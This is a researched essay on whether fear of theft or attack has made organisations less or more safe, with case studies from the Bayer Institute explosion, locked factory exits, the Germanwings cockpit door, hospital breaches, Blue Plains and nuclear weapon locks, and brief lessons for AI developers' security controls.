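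Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a release at one plant would kill 1,000 people. Each year, the chance of an accident causing it is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of an attacker causing it is 1 in 100,000. If publishing the scenario doubled the chance of an attack, it would add an average of 0.01 deaths a year. If pressure from neighbours then cut the chance of an accident by a fifth, it would prevent an average of 0.02 deaths a year, so publishing would be better. If the pressure cut the chance of an accident by only a twentieth, it would prevent 0.005, and secrecy would be better.

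Secrecy does the most direct harm when it keeps information from engineers or firefighters. Withholding information only from the public makes the owner less accountable, which may make the plant more dangerous over the years, but that effect is much harder to show.

The 1999 law mainly reduced accountability, because officials could still see the scenarios. The FBI's objection is good evidence that fear of attack caused the restriction, though chemical companies also had an interest in avoiding alarming headlines. This fear plausibly reduced safety, but the effect on accidents is unclear.

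### Bayer CropScience, 2008

On the night of 28 August 2008, workers at Institute were restarting a unit that used MIC to make methomyl, an insecticide ingredient. The unit sent waste methomyl to a steel vessel, where it broke down in hot solvent. This reaction gives off heat, so too much methomyl at once can burst the vessel. Safety devices blocked the flow of methomyl until the solvent was hot enough to break it down steadily. But the heater was too weak to heat the solvent enough, so operators routinely bypassed the devices, and managers knew.

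That night the operators also failed to fill the vessel with clean solvent first. It exploded at 10:33 p.m. and killed two workers, one at the scene and the other 41 days later. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) also cites faulty equipment and inadequate training on a new control system as causes, and none of these causes involved security.

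The explosion threw the vessel, which weighed more than two tons, north-east through the unit. A tank holding 13,800 pounds of MIC stood about 80 feet to the south-west. Bresland, who chaired the Safety Board, thought the vessel's direction was a matter of chance. Debris hit the protective steel blanket around the MIC tank but did not damage the tank itself.

People outside the plant needed to know quickly whether the smoke was poisonous. The Board's report, Bresland's testimony and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009), the record of a congressional hearing, show how little they learned:

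| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:33 p.m. | The vessel explodes |
| 10:39 and 10:42 | The guard at the plant's gate tells the county's emergency call centre that he can't give out information |
| About 10:50 | Bayer's incident commander sends word that the explosion has released no dangerous chemicals |
| 11:15 | The guard says his supervisor has told him to report only that there is an emergency and that the county should alert the community |
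| 11:19 | The county tells people near the plant to stay indoors |
| 11:24 | Bayer recommends the same for the town of St. Albans, across the river |
| 11:34 | The county extends the warning, which eventually covers about 40,000 people |
| Around midnight | A Bayer specialist at the county's emergency centre names three chemicals that may be involved |

The 10:50 message was wrong, because methomyl is itself toxic. The monitors meant to detect MIC near the unit had been out of order since May. Staff in Bayer's emergency centre didn't know this and assumed an alarm would sound if MIC escaped. Nobody established exactly what the smoke contained.

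This silence made it harder to protect people. Kent Carper, the president of the county commission, told Congress that he would have ordered an evacuation if he had known that heavy debris was flying near the MIC tank. Six volunteer firefighters later reported symptoms such as nausea, though none reported lasting effects. According to Bresland, they had approached the fire without breathing apparatus, apparently because Bayer's staff weren't wearing any.

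But the evidence doesn't support the claim that fear of terrorists kept staff silent and hampered the rescue. William Buckner, Bayer CropScience's chief executive, agreed at the hearing that staff had no reason that night to think the information was security-sensitive. The plant's manager said the guard had been overwhelmed. The county's call centre received more than 2,700 calls, and the guard got a busy line when he called. Bresland thought the guard was following orders to say little, but the county had complained about the same problem after a smaller accident in December 2007.

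Bayer did not cite security until January 2009, when the Safety Board was asking about MIC. The Institute plant was covered by the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002 because it stood on a navigable river. Under the Act, companies with waterside facilities must mark certain documents as "sensitive security information", which accident investigators can read but can't publish.

Several documents show what Bayer wanted from the Act. On 13 January, staff listed reasons for keeping the MIC documents confidential, and the only specific one was that the Board might use them to recommend that the plant store less MIC, or none. On 29 January, a Bayer safety manager wrote to the Coast Guard, which enforces the Act, about how to "possibly discourage [the Board] from even seeking this information". In February, a lawyer for Bayer urged the workplace safety regulator to strike out references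 to any equipment involving MIC or chlorine.

Bayer eventually claimed protection for about 2,000 pages that it had already given the Board, including training records and reports of near misses. Bresland, who had worked in the chemical industry for 35 years, couldn't see what such records had to do with security.

In written testimony to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in April 2009, Buckner said that Bayer had some legitimate security concerns, but conceded that it had also acted from "a desire to prevent the public debate from occurring in the first place". He also mentioned bad publicity and pressure to replace MIC. His admission matches the internal document from January.

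Some of the evidence favours Bayer. Its outside lawyers eventually judged that only about 12% of the documents they reviewed were security-sensitive. The Coast Guard did ask the Board to leave out of a public presentation one detail that an attacker could have used, the time of day when the plant moved MIC. The rules also encouraged companies to mark too many documents as sensitive. A company could be penalised for failing to mark a sensitive document, but the Coast Guard admiral at the hearing didn't know of any penalty for marking a harmless one. Bayer made the first decision about what was sensitive, much as AI developers do when they redact their own reports.

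Even so, a company that was mainly worried about attackers would probably have guarded the plant better. The St. Albans police chief told the hearing that the main entrance had no barricades and that someone could get in from the river by cutting a fence.

Security was largely a pretext for Bayer to withhold the documents. Its staff already wanted to keep MIC out of the investigation before they discussed national security, so they would very probably have sought secrecy even without a threat of terrorism.

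The Board could still read everything, so Bayer's security claims did not stop it from working out why the vessel exploded. But the Board has almost no power to order companies to change, so it relies on publishing what it finds. Bayer's claims, a pretext meant to make the company less accountable, forced the Board to delay a public meeting. They also took up so much time at the 37-person agency that investigators had to suspend their work on a fatal explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia.

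In October 2009 Congress banned the use of the security label to conceal violations or prevent embarrassment. West Virginia had already passed a law requiring companies to report such emergencies within 15 minutes. Bayer reduced its stocks of MIC and announced in January 2011 that it would stop making and using it. The company had feared that the investigation would recommend this, though it may also have had commercial reasons for stopping.

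### Nuclear Fuel Services, 2006

Government agencies decided to keep information secret about Nuclear Fuel Services, a company in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the US Navy's nuclear submarines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy* reports that in 2004 officials from the Navy's reactor programme found what they considered protected information on the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator.

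The regulator reacted by sealing every document about Nuclear Fuel Services and Virginia-based BWX Technologies, the only other company it licensed to handle highly enriched uranium. CBS News reports that the sealed documents included more than 1,740 from the public archive, and papers about the secrecy policy itself.

On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution spilled at the Erwin plant and pooled near an elevator shaft, according to the Center for Effective Government's *NRC to Release Documents on Spill*. Even a small amount of uranium in solution can go critical. This is more likely in a deep pool at the bottom of a shaft than in a thin layer on a floor, because fewer neutrons escape.

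The regulator later told Congress that a chain-reaction accident had nearly occurred, according to an Associated Press story in Green Nuclear Butterfly's *NRC cover up of potential criticality* (2007). Facing South's *More revelations about Nuclear Fuel Services Inc* (2007) reports that it was "only a matter of luck" that the spill was not more serious. World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* says that no workers were hurt.

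The regulator closed the plant for seven months and changed the terms of its licence. Members of the public had 20 days to request a hearing on the change, but the regulator stamped the notice "official use only", so the public could not read it. Physics Today's *Secrecy shrouds accident at nuclear plant* adds that even Congress learned which company was involved only because Gregory Jaczko, one of the regulator's five commissioners, named it.

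The public learned of the spill in May 2007, 14 months after it happened, from the regulator's annual report to Congress. In June the commissioners told their staff to reconsider the secrecy policy. In July the regulator released documents about the spill and offered a new chance to request a hearing (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Releases Documents Concerning NFS Uranium Spill*, 2007). A memorandum in August ordered the release of more documents on both companies.

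Unlike Bayer's claims, this policy can't have been a pretext for hiding the spill, because the regulator adopted it about two years earlier. The best explanation is that the regulator feared an enemy could learn about the Navy's fuel. But it didn't need to seal everything. In July 2007 it published a redacted transcript of a closed meeting about the plant's safety record, and it could have redacted and published the hearing notice too.

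The company and its regulator both knew about the spill and acted on it, so the people best placed to prevent another one had the facts. The secrecy mainly reduced accountability, because neighbours had no way of knowing about the spill and so couldn't ask whether the new licence terms were strict enough. It is plausible that fear of spying reduced safety at Erwin, but the effect is uncertain. The case is also weak evidence about companies, because Nuclear Fuel Services did not choose the secrecy policy.

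### Texas, 2014

On 17 April 2013, a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, caught fire and exploded. Fifteen people died, 12 of them firefighters and other emergency responders. The depot stored ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode in a fire and that terrorists have used to make bombs. Federal law requires companies to report their stocks of hazardous chemicals every year to the state, local emergency planners and the fire department. Texas had been giving these reports to members of the public on request.

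In 2014 the office of Texas attorney general Greg Abbott ruled that a state law against terrorism required the state to keep these inventories confidential. Abbott suggested that residents could ask the companies instead. Some companies turned reporters away when they tried this, so in practice a company could often keep its inventory from its neighbours.

The ruling did not contribute to the explosion, which happened a year earlier. The depot's owner had reported its ammonium nitrate to the state before the fire. But such a report protects firefighters only if they have read it and know how the chemical behaves in a fire.

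The security argument for the ruling has some merit, because a bomb-maker would like to know where to find tons of ammonium nitrate. But if residents could get the information by asking a company, so could a bomb-maker. Residents also had good reason to want it. The explosion in West wrecked a nursing home and an apartment building and damaged nearby schools, and people who know what a depot contains can object before anyone puts such buildings next to it.

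The ruling was based on an anti-terrorism law, so fear of attack plausibly reduced what Texans could find out. Another possible explanation is that the ruling was meant to spare companies awkward questions after the disaster in West, Texas. Firefighters and emergency planners still received the inventories, so the ruling should not have hampered a rescue. But residents could no longer rely on the state to tell them what nearby companies were storing.

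## When have measures against theft or attack disabled a safeguard?

A padlock on a fire exit does harm more directly than the Texas ruling, which made it harder for people to find out about a danger. The closest precedents for a firm giving up safety to protect against theft are two factory fires, 80 years apart, in which workers died behind locked doors. Aircraft and hospitals offer less obvious examples.

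### The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory, 1911

The Triangle company made women's blouses on the top three floors of a New York building with two staircases. Workers usually left on the Greene Street side, where a watchman looked into their handbags. The company had no watchman on the Washington Place side, and workers on the ninth floor could not open that exit during a fire that killed 146 people.

The owners, Isaac Harris and Max Blanck, stood trial for manslaughter that December. Harris testified that the company had once had six workers arrested for stealing shirtwaists and that, after some of them sued, it began searching everyone instead. He put losses from theft at about $25 a year, according to Forverts' *Triangle Boss a Witness* (1911). When the defence lawyer objected to the questions about theft, the judge explained that they could show whether it was logical to believe the owners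 had locked the doors against thieves, particularly the door without a watchman.

In the trial extracts in Famous Trials' *Testimony of Charles M. Laugh (fireman)*, several workers testified that they had tried the ninth-floor door and found it locked. An engineer testified that the Washington Place stairs, unlike those on the other side, showed almost no wear. The defence replied that staff rarely needed the Washington Place stairs, which would explain the lack of wear equally well.

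A defence witness, Mae Levantini, said that the key hung from the door on a string, but also that the door was locked until she turned the key. Even on her account, people in thick smoke might have had to find the key and turn it before they could leave.

The most direct evidence of motive came from Robert Wolfson, who had worked for the company for eight or nine years. According to Famous Trials' *Triangle Case to the Jury Today*, Wolfson testified that Harris told him after the fire, "Sure the doors were locked; I wouldn't let them rob my fortune." Blanck swore that there were no locked doors on the premises.

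The jury acquitted both men. The judge had told the jurors that they could convict only if the owners personally knew the door was locked and the lock had caused the death of one particular worker, Margaret Schwartz. According to Famous Trials' *Triangle Owners Acquitted by Jury*, he added that a lesser charge might not have required such knowledge. One juror said afterwards that he believed the door was locked but wasn't certain the owners knew. In Forverts' *Confessions of a Triangle Juror* (1911), he suggested that a frightened worker might have locked it by accident. He also thought witnesses on both sides had lied.

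The acquittal therefore reveals little about why the company kept the door locked. Smithsonian magazine's *The Deadly 1991 Hamlet Fire Exposed the High Cost of “Cheap”* notes that supervisors of the period also locked doors to keep people working and to keep out union organisers, and Triangle's workers had recently been on strike. But locking one exit and searching handbags at the other makes most sense as a precaution against theft. By the test set out earlier, it is established that the company gave up an exit because it feared theft, although it remains uncertain what the owners knew on the day of the fire.

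The searches and the lock were a bad bargain even for the owners. Harris testified that two fires in 1902 had cost them $31,000, as much as 1,240 years of theft at $25 a year. Workers might have stolen more without these measures, since both sides agreed in court that a worker's handbag could hold four shirtwaists. But one worker pointed out that a bookkeeper counted the shirtwaists when they came back, according to the Kheel Center's *Vol. 2 (pp. 677-1996)*, a researcher's notes on the transcript. The company could therefore notice theft without obstructing anyone's escape.

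### Imperial Food Products, 1991

On 3 September 1991, a hydraulic line separated near a gas-fired fryer at Imperial Food Products' chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina. The fluid caught fire, and smoke filled much of the building in under two minutes. Twenty-five people died. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Chicken Processing Plant Fires* (1991) reports that 12 of them died in a large cooler, where workers had taken refuge after finding one exit locked and a trailer blocking the loading dock. The fire cut seven others off from every exit, so unlocking the doors probably wouldn't have saved them.

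State investigators concluded that the owner, Emmett Roe, had ordered the doors locked from the outside. Workers told them the doors were locked to prevent theft of chicken, according to The Virginian-Pilot. The maintenance worker who fitted one of the padlocks said Roe had given him the same reason.

The historian Bryant Simon, who wrote a book about the fire, rejects this explanation. In Daily Journal's *Temple University professor penning book on Hamlet's Imperial Foods tragedy*, he says the workers "weren't stealing chickens". In BackStory's *The Hamlet Fire*, he says that flies were getting in through a back door that workers used to throw away boxes or go out to smoke. Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) kept complaining about the flies. A maintenance man suggested locking the door, and the USDA agreed.

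Roe could have locked the doors for fear of theft even if nobody was stealing chicken. Keeping out flies is a good explanation for locking the back door, but a less obvious reason to lock other exits, including one from the break room. Roe may also have had several reasons. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists theft, vandalism and flies together. He also had a record of neglecting safety. Inspectors had found blocked emergency exits at his plant in Pennsylvania.

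A trial might have clarified Roe's motives, but he pleaded guilty to 25 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was sentenced to nearly 20 years. The Seattle Times' *Plant Owner Sentenced To Prison In 25 Fire Deaths* (1992) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges against two managers in return for the plea. Fear of theft plausibly led to the locked doors, but this has not been established. If Simon is right, the plant instead gave up fire protection for the sake of cleaner food. The USDA's inspectors came often and cared about flies, while the state's workplace safety inspectors had not visited in 11 years.

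Three months earlier, a similar fire had broken out at a Tyson Foods chicken plant in Arkansas. All 115 people there got out within three minutes, and nobody was hurt. Tyson held regular fire drills and had built fire-resistant walls around its cookers, so unlocked exits don't fully explain the outcome. But the case shows that a company could run a chicken plant without locking its workers in.

### The cockpit door

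After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that an intruder could not break down. Such a door also has to let the crew in if the pilots become ill. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, described in its 2016 report on Germanwings Flight 9525 how the door of the Airbus A320 did both:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone outside uses the keypad to ask to come in | A buzzer sounds for one second, and a pilot can unlock the door |
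| Someone outside enters the emergency code | The buzzer sounds for 15 seconds, then the door unlocks for five seconds unless a pilot prevents it |
| A pilot moves the switch to "lock" | The door stays shut and the keypad stops working for five minutes |

Pilots need to be able to override the emergency code for the cockpit door because a hijacker could force a flight attendant to reveal it. But the override also allows one pilot to lock the other out.

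On 24 March 2015 the captain of Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and within about a minute the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The cockpit recorder later picked up a single short buzz, followed by knocking, shouting and violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside about six and a half minutes after the buzz, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded that the door's security requirements had made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the crash.

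In the Germanwings crash, the locked cockpit door defeated a safeguard by keeping out the second pilot, who could otherwise have taken over. The case isn't an example of a firm giving up protection against accidents, because the crash was deliberate and regulators, rather than Germanwings, had insisted on such doors.

The loss has to be weighed against the hijackings that stronger doors may have prevented. In November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed, killing 33, which brings the deaths in the two crashes to 183. The attacks of September 2001 killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers. If the doors had a 6% chance of preventing one more attack on that scale, they would on average have saved about as many lives as were lost in the two crashes, even if they saved nobody else.

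That calculation may overstate the doors' benefit, because passengers now fight back and airports search people more thoroughly, which might have stopped such an attack anyway. But it may also overstate their harm, because it assumes that a weaker door would have saved everyone on both flights. When EgyptAir Flight 990 went into a dive in 1999, the captain got back into the cockpit and still couldn't save the aircraft. US investigators attributed the crash to the relief co-pilot's actions, a finding Egypt disputed. On balance, the strengthened doors were probably worth having.

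Airlines could also reduce the danger without weakening the door. European regulators responded to the Germanwings crash by recommending that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, as American airlines already required. A flight attendant could then open the door for a pilot locked outside, if the pilot at the controls didn't stop them. In 2016 the regulators let airlines drop this precaution once the airlines had assessed the risks themselves. The BEA's recommendations concentrated on pilots' mental health and on when doctors should break confidentiality, which address why the co-pilot was dangerous.

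### Hospitals after a data breach

After a data breach, a hospital may require longer passwords, add a second identity check or log staff out of unattended computers sooner. Each change makes records harder to steal but can also delay a nurse or doctor who needs to order a test. One of the first tests for a suspected heart attack is an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity.

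*Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality* (Choi, Johnson and Lehmann, 2019) looked for such an effect by combining the US government's list of health data breaches with Medicare's public figures on hospital care for 2012 to 2016. The data covered 3,025 hospitals, with 14,297 yearly observations. About one hospital in ten had suffered a breach.

The researchers compared how care changed at hospitals that had a breach with how it changed at other hospitals over the same period. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the death rate fell from 15% to 14.7% at breached hospitals and from 15% to 14.4% elsewhere. The method would attribute the 0.3-percentage-point difference to the breach and what followed it.

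At hospitals that had a breach, patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an ECG in the three years afterward. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points relative to other hospitals, or up to 36 extra deaths per 10,000 heart attack patients. An earlier paper by Choi and Johnson found increases of about 0.34 points in the first year and 0.45 in the second, but it used much the same public records, so it is not independent confirmation.

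Choi and colleagues blame the new security measures, because a theft of records doesn't by itself slow down an ECG. Their suspicion is reasonable, but their data show which hospitals had breaches, not what each hospital then did to its computers. A hospital may also lose money, staff or managers' attention after a breach. Some hospitals may already have been getting worse, and poor management could have caused both the breach and the decline in care. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between hospitals, such as size, but not the effect of a problem that develops at about the same time as the breach.

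In the Medicare figures, the longer ECG waits and the extra deaths largely concern different people. The published ECG times mostly cover emergency patients whom a hospital discharged or sent elsewhere, while the death rates cover older patients whom it admitted. Medicare also calculates each death rate from three years of data, so successive figures overlap and it is hard to tell exactly when deaths began to rise.

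Fear of another theft may have made these hospitals less safe. A study that timed logins and ECGs before and after each security change would be much better evidence, particularly if some hospitals made the change earlier than others for unrelated reasons.

### When the attack itself does the harm

Weak security can also kill patients. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays. An attack may leave hospital staff with no access to records or test results, which is far worse than a slow login.

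*Hacked to Pieces?*, a 2023 paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, estimates that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Normally about 3 in 100 Medicare patients die during a hospital stay. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died. These patients had arrived before the attack, so the increase can't simply be the result of ambulances taking healthier people elsewhere.

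Some attacks have less clear effects. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted hospitals across England. Ghafur and colleagues found fewer admissions and many cancelled appointments, but no increase in deaths. They warned that deaths are a crude measure of harm to patients.

A rough calculation can compare the two kinds of harm. Suppose a hospital treats 200 heart attacks a year. If new security measures really raised the death rate by 0.36 percentage points for three years, about two more patients would die. If ransomware struck while 200 Medicare patients were in the hospital and raised their death rate from 3% to 4%, two more would also die. The measures would then have to prevent about one attack every three years to prevent as many deaths as they caused.

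Few hospitals face attacks that often, so on these figures the measures would do more harm than good. But 0.36 points is the highest estimate in the 2019 study, and the measures may not have caused the increase. They also protect patients' privacy, which the comparison leaves out. Some defences, such as keeping spare copies of records offline, make an attack less damaging without slowing bedside care.

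### Accepted costs and unforeseen ones

Anyone who padlocks an exit can work out that people won't be able to leave through it, even if they underestimate the danger. Harris had more reason than most to think about this, because he had seen five fires at his company before 1911. By contrast, someone choosing a hospital's password rules may never have thought about how they could affect heart attack patients.

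Fear of theft can lead to either kind of harm, but they have to be prevented in different ways. Penalties and inspections can discourage an owner from knowingly locking people in. They do little about a side effect that nobody has noticed. To prevent that, someone who understands the safeguard has to examine the security measure before it is introduced, which may not happen if different people handle safety and security. Bieder and Pettersen Gould point out that security screeners and safety staff at airports have different training and use different technology.

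Side effects that are unforeseen at first become known over time. The designers of the cockpit door had planned for pilots who fell ill. The Mozambican crash, 16 months before the Germanwings crash, also showed airlines and regulators that a pilot could use the door to lock out a colleague. Similarly, a hospital that now makes its logins slower without checking the effect on emergency care is taking a risk that researchers have already described.

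Staff often notice the problem first and work around it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, argues that the most dedicated workers will defeat any measure that gets in the way of their job. They prop locked doors open with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. This may restore the safeguard, but it also makes theft possible again, and managers may go on believing that the lock works. A hospital that finds passwords taped to its emergency room computers should therefore suspect that its logins are too slow, and time them before reprimanding staff.

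## When has fear of attack made organisations safer?

Fear of attack can also lead an organisation to remove a hazard it has tolerated for years. A sewage works in Washington did so within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. American chemical security rules and the locks on nuclear weapons are less clear-cut examples.

### Blue Plains

The Blue Plains plant treats sewage from Washington and several suburbs. In September 2001 it was disinfecting the water with chlorine, stored as a pressurised liquid in rail cars four miles from the Capitol. The liquid turns into a poisonous gas if it escapes. A White House council later estimated that an attack on one chlorine rail car in a city could kill up to 17,500 people, according to *Securing Wastewater Facilities* (2007), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office.

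*Fearing Attack, Blue Plains Ceases Toxic Chemical Use* (Leonnig and Hsu, 2001) reports that the plant's managers wanted the chlorine gone at once and asked the EPA for permission to stop disinfecting the sewage. The EPA discouraged this and suggested concrete barricades or buried tanks, but the plant's engineers thought these unworkable or too slow. The plant moved up to 900 tons of chlorine and sulphur dioxide away at night, under guard, and set up a temporary system that used sodium hypochlorite, a strong bleach that stays liquid if it spills.

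Hawkins, testifying to Congress as head of the utility, said the temporary system was working within 60 days of the attacks (*Preventing Chemical Terrorism*). That is slightly too early, because Leonnig and Hsu wrote on the 60th day that the switch was still up to two weeks away. Ridgley (2004), in *Water Woes in a Post 9/11 World*, says the system was working within 100 days. The permanent system followed in October 2003.

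Hawkins puts the total cost at $16.4 million, and GAO puts it at just under $13 million. The plant's yearly bill for disinfectant also rose from about $800,000 to more than $2 million. In return, 1.7 million people living nearby were no longer at risk from a release of the gas.

Blue Plains would have switched from chlorine to bleach even without the fear of attack. Military neighbours and campaigners had been asking for the change since 1991, and staff who were worried about accidents had already added it to the plant's building programme. In November 2001, the permanent system was due by December 2002. Fear of attack therefore brought the change forward by about a year, or by nearly two if the permanent system would have been late in any case. Jerry Johnson, who ran the utility in 2001, said it might not have gone so far if the plant had not been in a targeted city. Saving money can't explain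 the hurry, because bleach cost more. The evidence establishes that fear of attack made the plant safer sooner, but not that the plant would have kept its chlorine without that fear.

The temporary system cost nearly $1 million. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 5,000 people. Removing the chlorine a year early would then prevent half a death on average. US agencies at the time commonly valued preventing one death at several million dollars, so the temporary system would have been worth building even without the risk of an attack. But concern about accidents had led only to a slow construction project, until concern about an attack got the temporary system working in under four months.

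The quick removal had some safety drawbacks. Managers would not tell reporters where they had sent the rail cars, so people near the new location may not have known about them. Bleach also takes more deliveries. One Maryland plant told GAO that it chose ultraviolet light, which is more expensive, partly to avoid the extra traffic.

Fear did not have the same effect everywhere. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which runs the plants that supply Washington's drinking water, kept using chlorine gas until January 2010, according to DC Water's *DC WASA is Notified of Change in Water Treatment Disinfection* (2009). Blue Plains may have moved faster because it had already designed a replacement. Across the country, 85 of the 206 large sewage works that answered a GAO survey were still using the gas about five years after the attacks.

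Many of the works that did switch probably had several motives. An engineering executive told Leonnig and Hsu that the rising cost of security was a major reason for utilities to abandon liquid chlorine. Bleach may be cheaper overall for a plant that has to pay for guards and patrols. In a 2006 Center for American Progress survey, sites that had switched to safer chemicals cited security, safety, avoiding regulation and business reasons.

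### The chemical security rules

From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security regulated chemical sites that terrorists might attack or steal from. Sites had to report large stocks of any of about 300 chemicals. The department sorted the most dangerous sites into four high-risk tiers and required them to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, background checks and computer security. The rules exempted sewage works like Blue Plains, as well as waterside plants covered by the maritime security law that Bayer had invoked.

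The rules did not require anyone to use safer chemicals. In *Securing Our Nation's Chemical Facilities*, testimony for an alliance of unions and environmental groups, Wilson (2019) objected that the rules treated chemical hazards as permanent and merely surrounded them with security. But a site that got rid of enough of its chemicals could leave the high-risk tiers and stop paying to meet the standards. David Wulf, a senior official at the department, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June 2018 that about 4,000 sites had left after changing their processes or stocks. At the time, 3,395 sites remained.

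Wulf gave no breakdown of the 4,000, and a site can leave the tiers without becoming any safer:

| Why a site leaves the high-risk tiers | Does this reduce the danger of an accident? |
|---|---|
| It switches to a safer or more dilute chemical | Yes |
| It keeps less of the chemical | Usually, though it may need more deliveries |
| It moves its stock to another site | Not necessarily, because the other site now holds more |
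| Its owner sells or closes it | Perhaps, but the rules may not be the reason |
| The department changes its risk calculation | No |

The department's records show that the last two rows matter. CISA, which later ran the programme, lists sale or closure among the typical reasons for leaving it in *CFATS Monthly Statistics*. By June 2014 the department had provisionally labelled more than 8,895 sites high-risk, but the rules then covered only 4,019 (DHS, 2014). Some of the others had never been high-risk. The department had first judged them from a short form, then revised that judgement after a fuller assessment. *The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (Wulf, 2018) reports that a new way of calculating risk removed another 15% of the sites then in the tiers.

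Wilson welcomed the reported reductions but wanted the department to check them, which would now be difficult. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) reports that when government auditors asked for the programme's old data, CISA no longer had it in a form they could readily review.

The rules plausibly made many sites safer. Sites saved money by leaving the tiers, and thousands reportedly reduced or replaced their chemicals, but nobody can say how many did so because of the rules. The government feared terrorists, and its rules made dangerous chemicals more expensive to keep, so companies had a reason to cut back even if they didn't fear terrorists themselves.

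Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023. Senator Rand Paul had argued that it burdened businesses and duplicated other agencies' work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) found that at least 550 of the 3,300 regulated sites also came under other federal programmes.

The lapse could have shown how much the rules had achieved. If sites had restocked dangerous chemicals once it became cheaper to hold them, the rules had probably been keeping stocks down. But sites also stopped having to report their stocks, so this evidence was no longer collected. CISA estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals within about four months, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*. Some of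 those sites would have acquired the chemicals anyway, because sites had always moved in and out of the programme.

The effect on security is a little clearer. About 160 inspections a month stopped, and more than a third of past inspections had found gaps, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks* reports that the secretary of homeland security said a few sites had cancelled planned security improvements. By June 2026 CISA still had not assessed the overall effect of losing the programme, and its chemical security staff had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year.

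### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapon designers have to prevent both accidental explosions and deliberate misuse. A 1958 RAND study led by Fred Iklé examined the two dangers together. The United States then developed separate protections against each.

Coded locks on nuclear weapons came first. By 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, and members of Congress found some of them lightly guarded. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons. The lock, called a **permissive action link**, keeps part of the weapon's arming system disconnected until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

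Protection against accidents developed over a longer period. In a typical design, ordinary explosives must go off at several points at once to squeeze the nuclear core. Designers therefore tried to make weapons **one-point safe**, which means that if a fire or a bullet sets off the explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT must be below one in a million.

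A weapon's electrical system can also fail. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the weapons' electrical parts, later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In the 1970s Sandia introduced a system with two kinds of part:

- **Strong links** keep electricity away from the detonators unless they receive a distinctive signal that a fire or short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce.
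- **Weak links** are parts that the weapon needs in order to work, designed to fail early in a fire. The weapon is then dead before the heat can destroy the strong links.

Some of these features help with both problems. A thief who tries to hot-wire a weapon has to get past the strong links too. Explosives that are hard to set off make a weapon safer in a plane crash or if an attacker shoots at it. But neither kind of protection replaces the other. A coded lock can't stop a fire from setting off the ordinary explosives and scattering plutonium, and a strong link won't stop an officer who has the proper equipment and uses it without orders.

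Some commanders resisted the locks because they feared being unable to fire. A lock might jam, or an enemy might destroy the communications needed to send the code. Some also resented the suggestion that their officers couldn't be trusted. The US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles, partly because submarines are hard to reach by radio. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set its Minuteman missiles' launch codes to eight zeros, which would have made the codes useless, but the Air Force denied it.

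Fear of theft and misuse led to the locks on nuclear weapons, but most of the protection against accidents came from worry about accidents. Nuclear weapons are therefore good evidence that security and safety can be compatible, but weaker evidence that fear of attack improves safety.

### What separates these cases from the harmful ones?

One possible explanation is that these organisations removed the hazard instead of hiding it. This fits Blue Plains very well. Once the chlorine was gone, neither a terrorist nor a careless worker could release it, and nobody needed to keep its location secret. By contrast, when the EPA took chemical plants' safety plans offline, the tanks remained in place.

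But removal isn't essential, since nuclear weapons became safer while remaining nuclear weapons. A more useful test may be what happens when a security measure blocks the wrong person or gets stuck. A jammed lock on a nuclear weapon keeps it from going off, while a jammed lock on a fire exit can trap people in a fire. A lock is usually compatible with safety when it stops someone from doing something dangerous, and a threat to safety when it stops someone from escaping or helping. The commanders who objected to coded locks thought of a weapon that wouldn't fire as the disaster, so they saw the lock as more like the one on a fire exit.

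AI developers face both situations. A control meant to stop people from copying a model's weights can fail without causing an accident, but one that locks out safety testers can leave a fault undiscovered. Developers can't remove the hazard as Blue Plains did, because the abilities that attract thieves are usually the ones developers want to sell. They can, however, give outside reviewers secure access.

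Another possible factor is **giving safety staff a say in security decisions**. Blue Plains put safety, engineering and maintenance staff on a committee to keep the old chlorine system safe until it closed. The committee probably helped during the changeover, but Hawkins does not credit it with the decision to switch. The chemical security rules offer little evidence either way. They called for input from at least one employee where practicable, but this had to be someone the site's security officer judged to know about site security, not necessarily a safety specialist.

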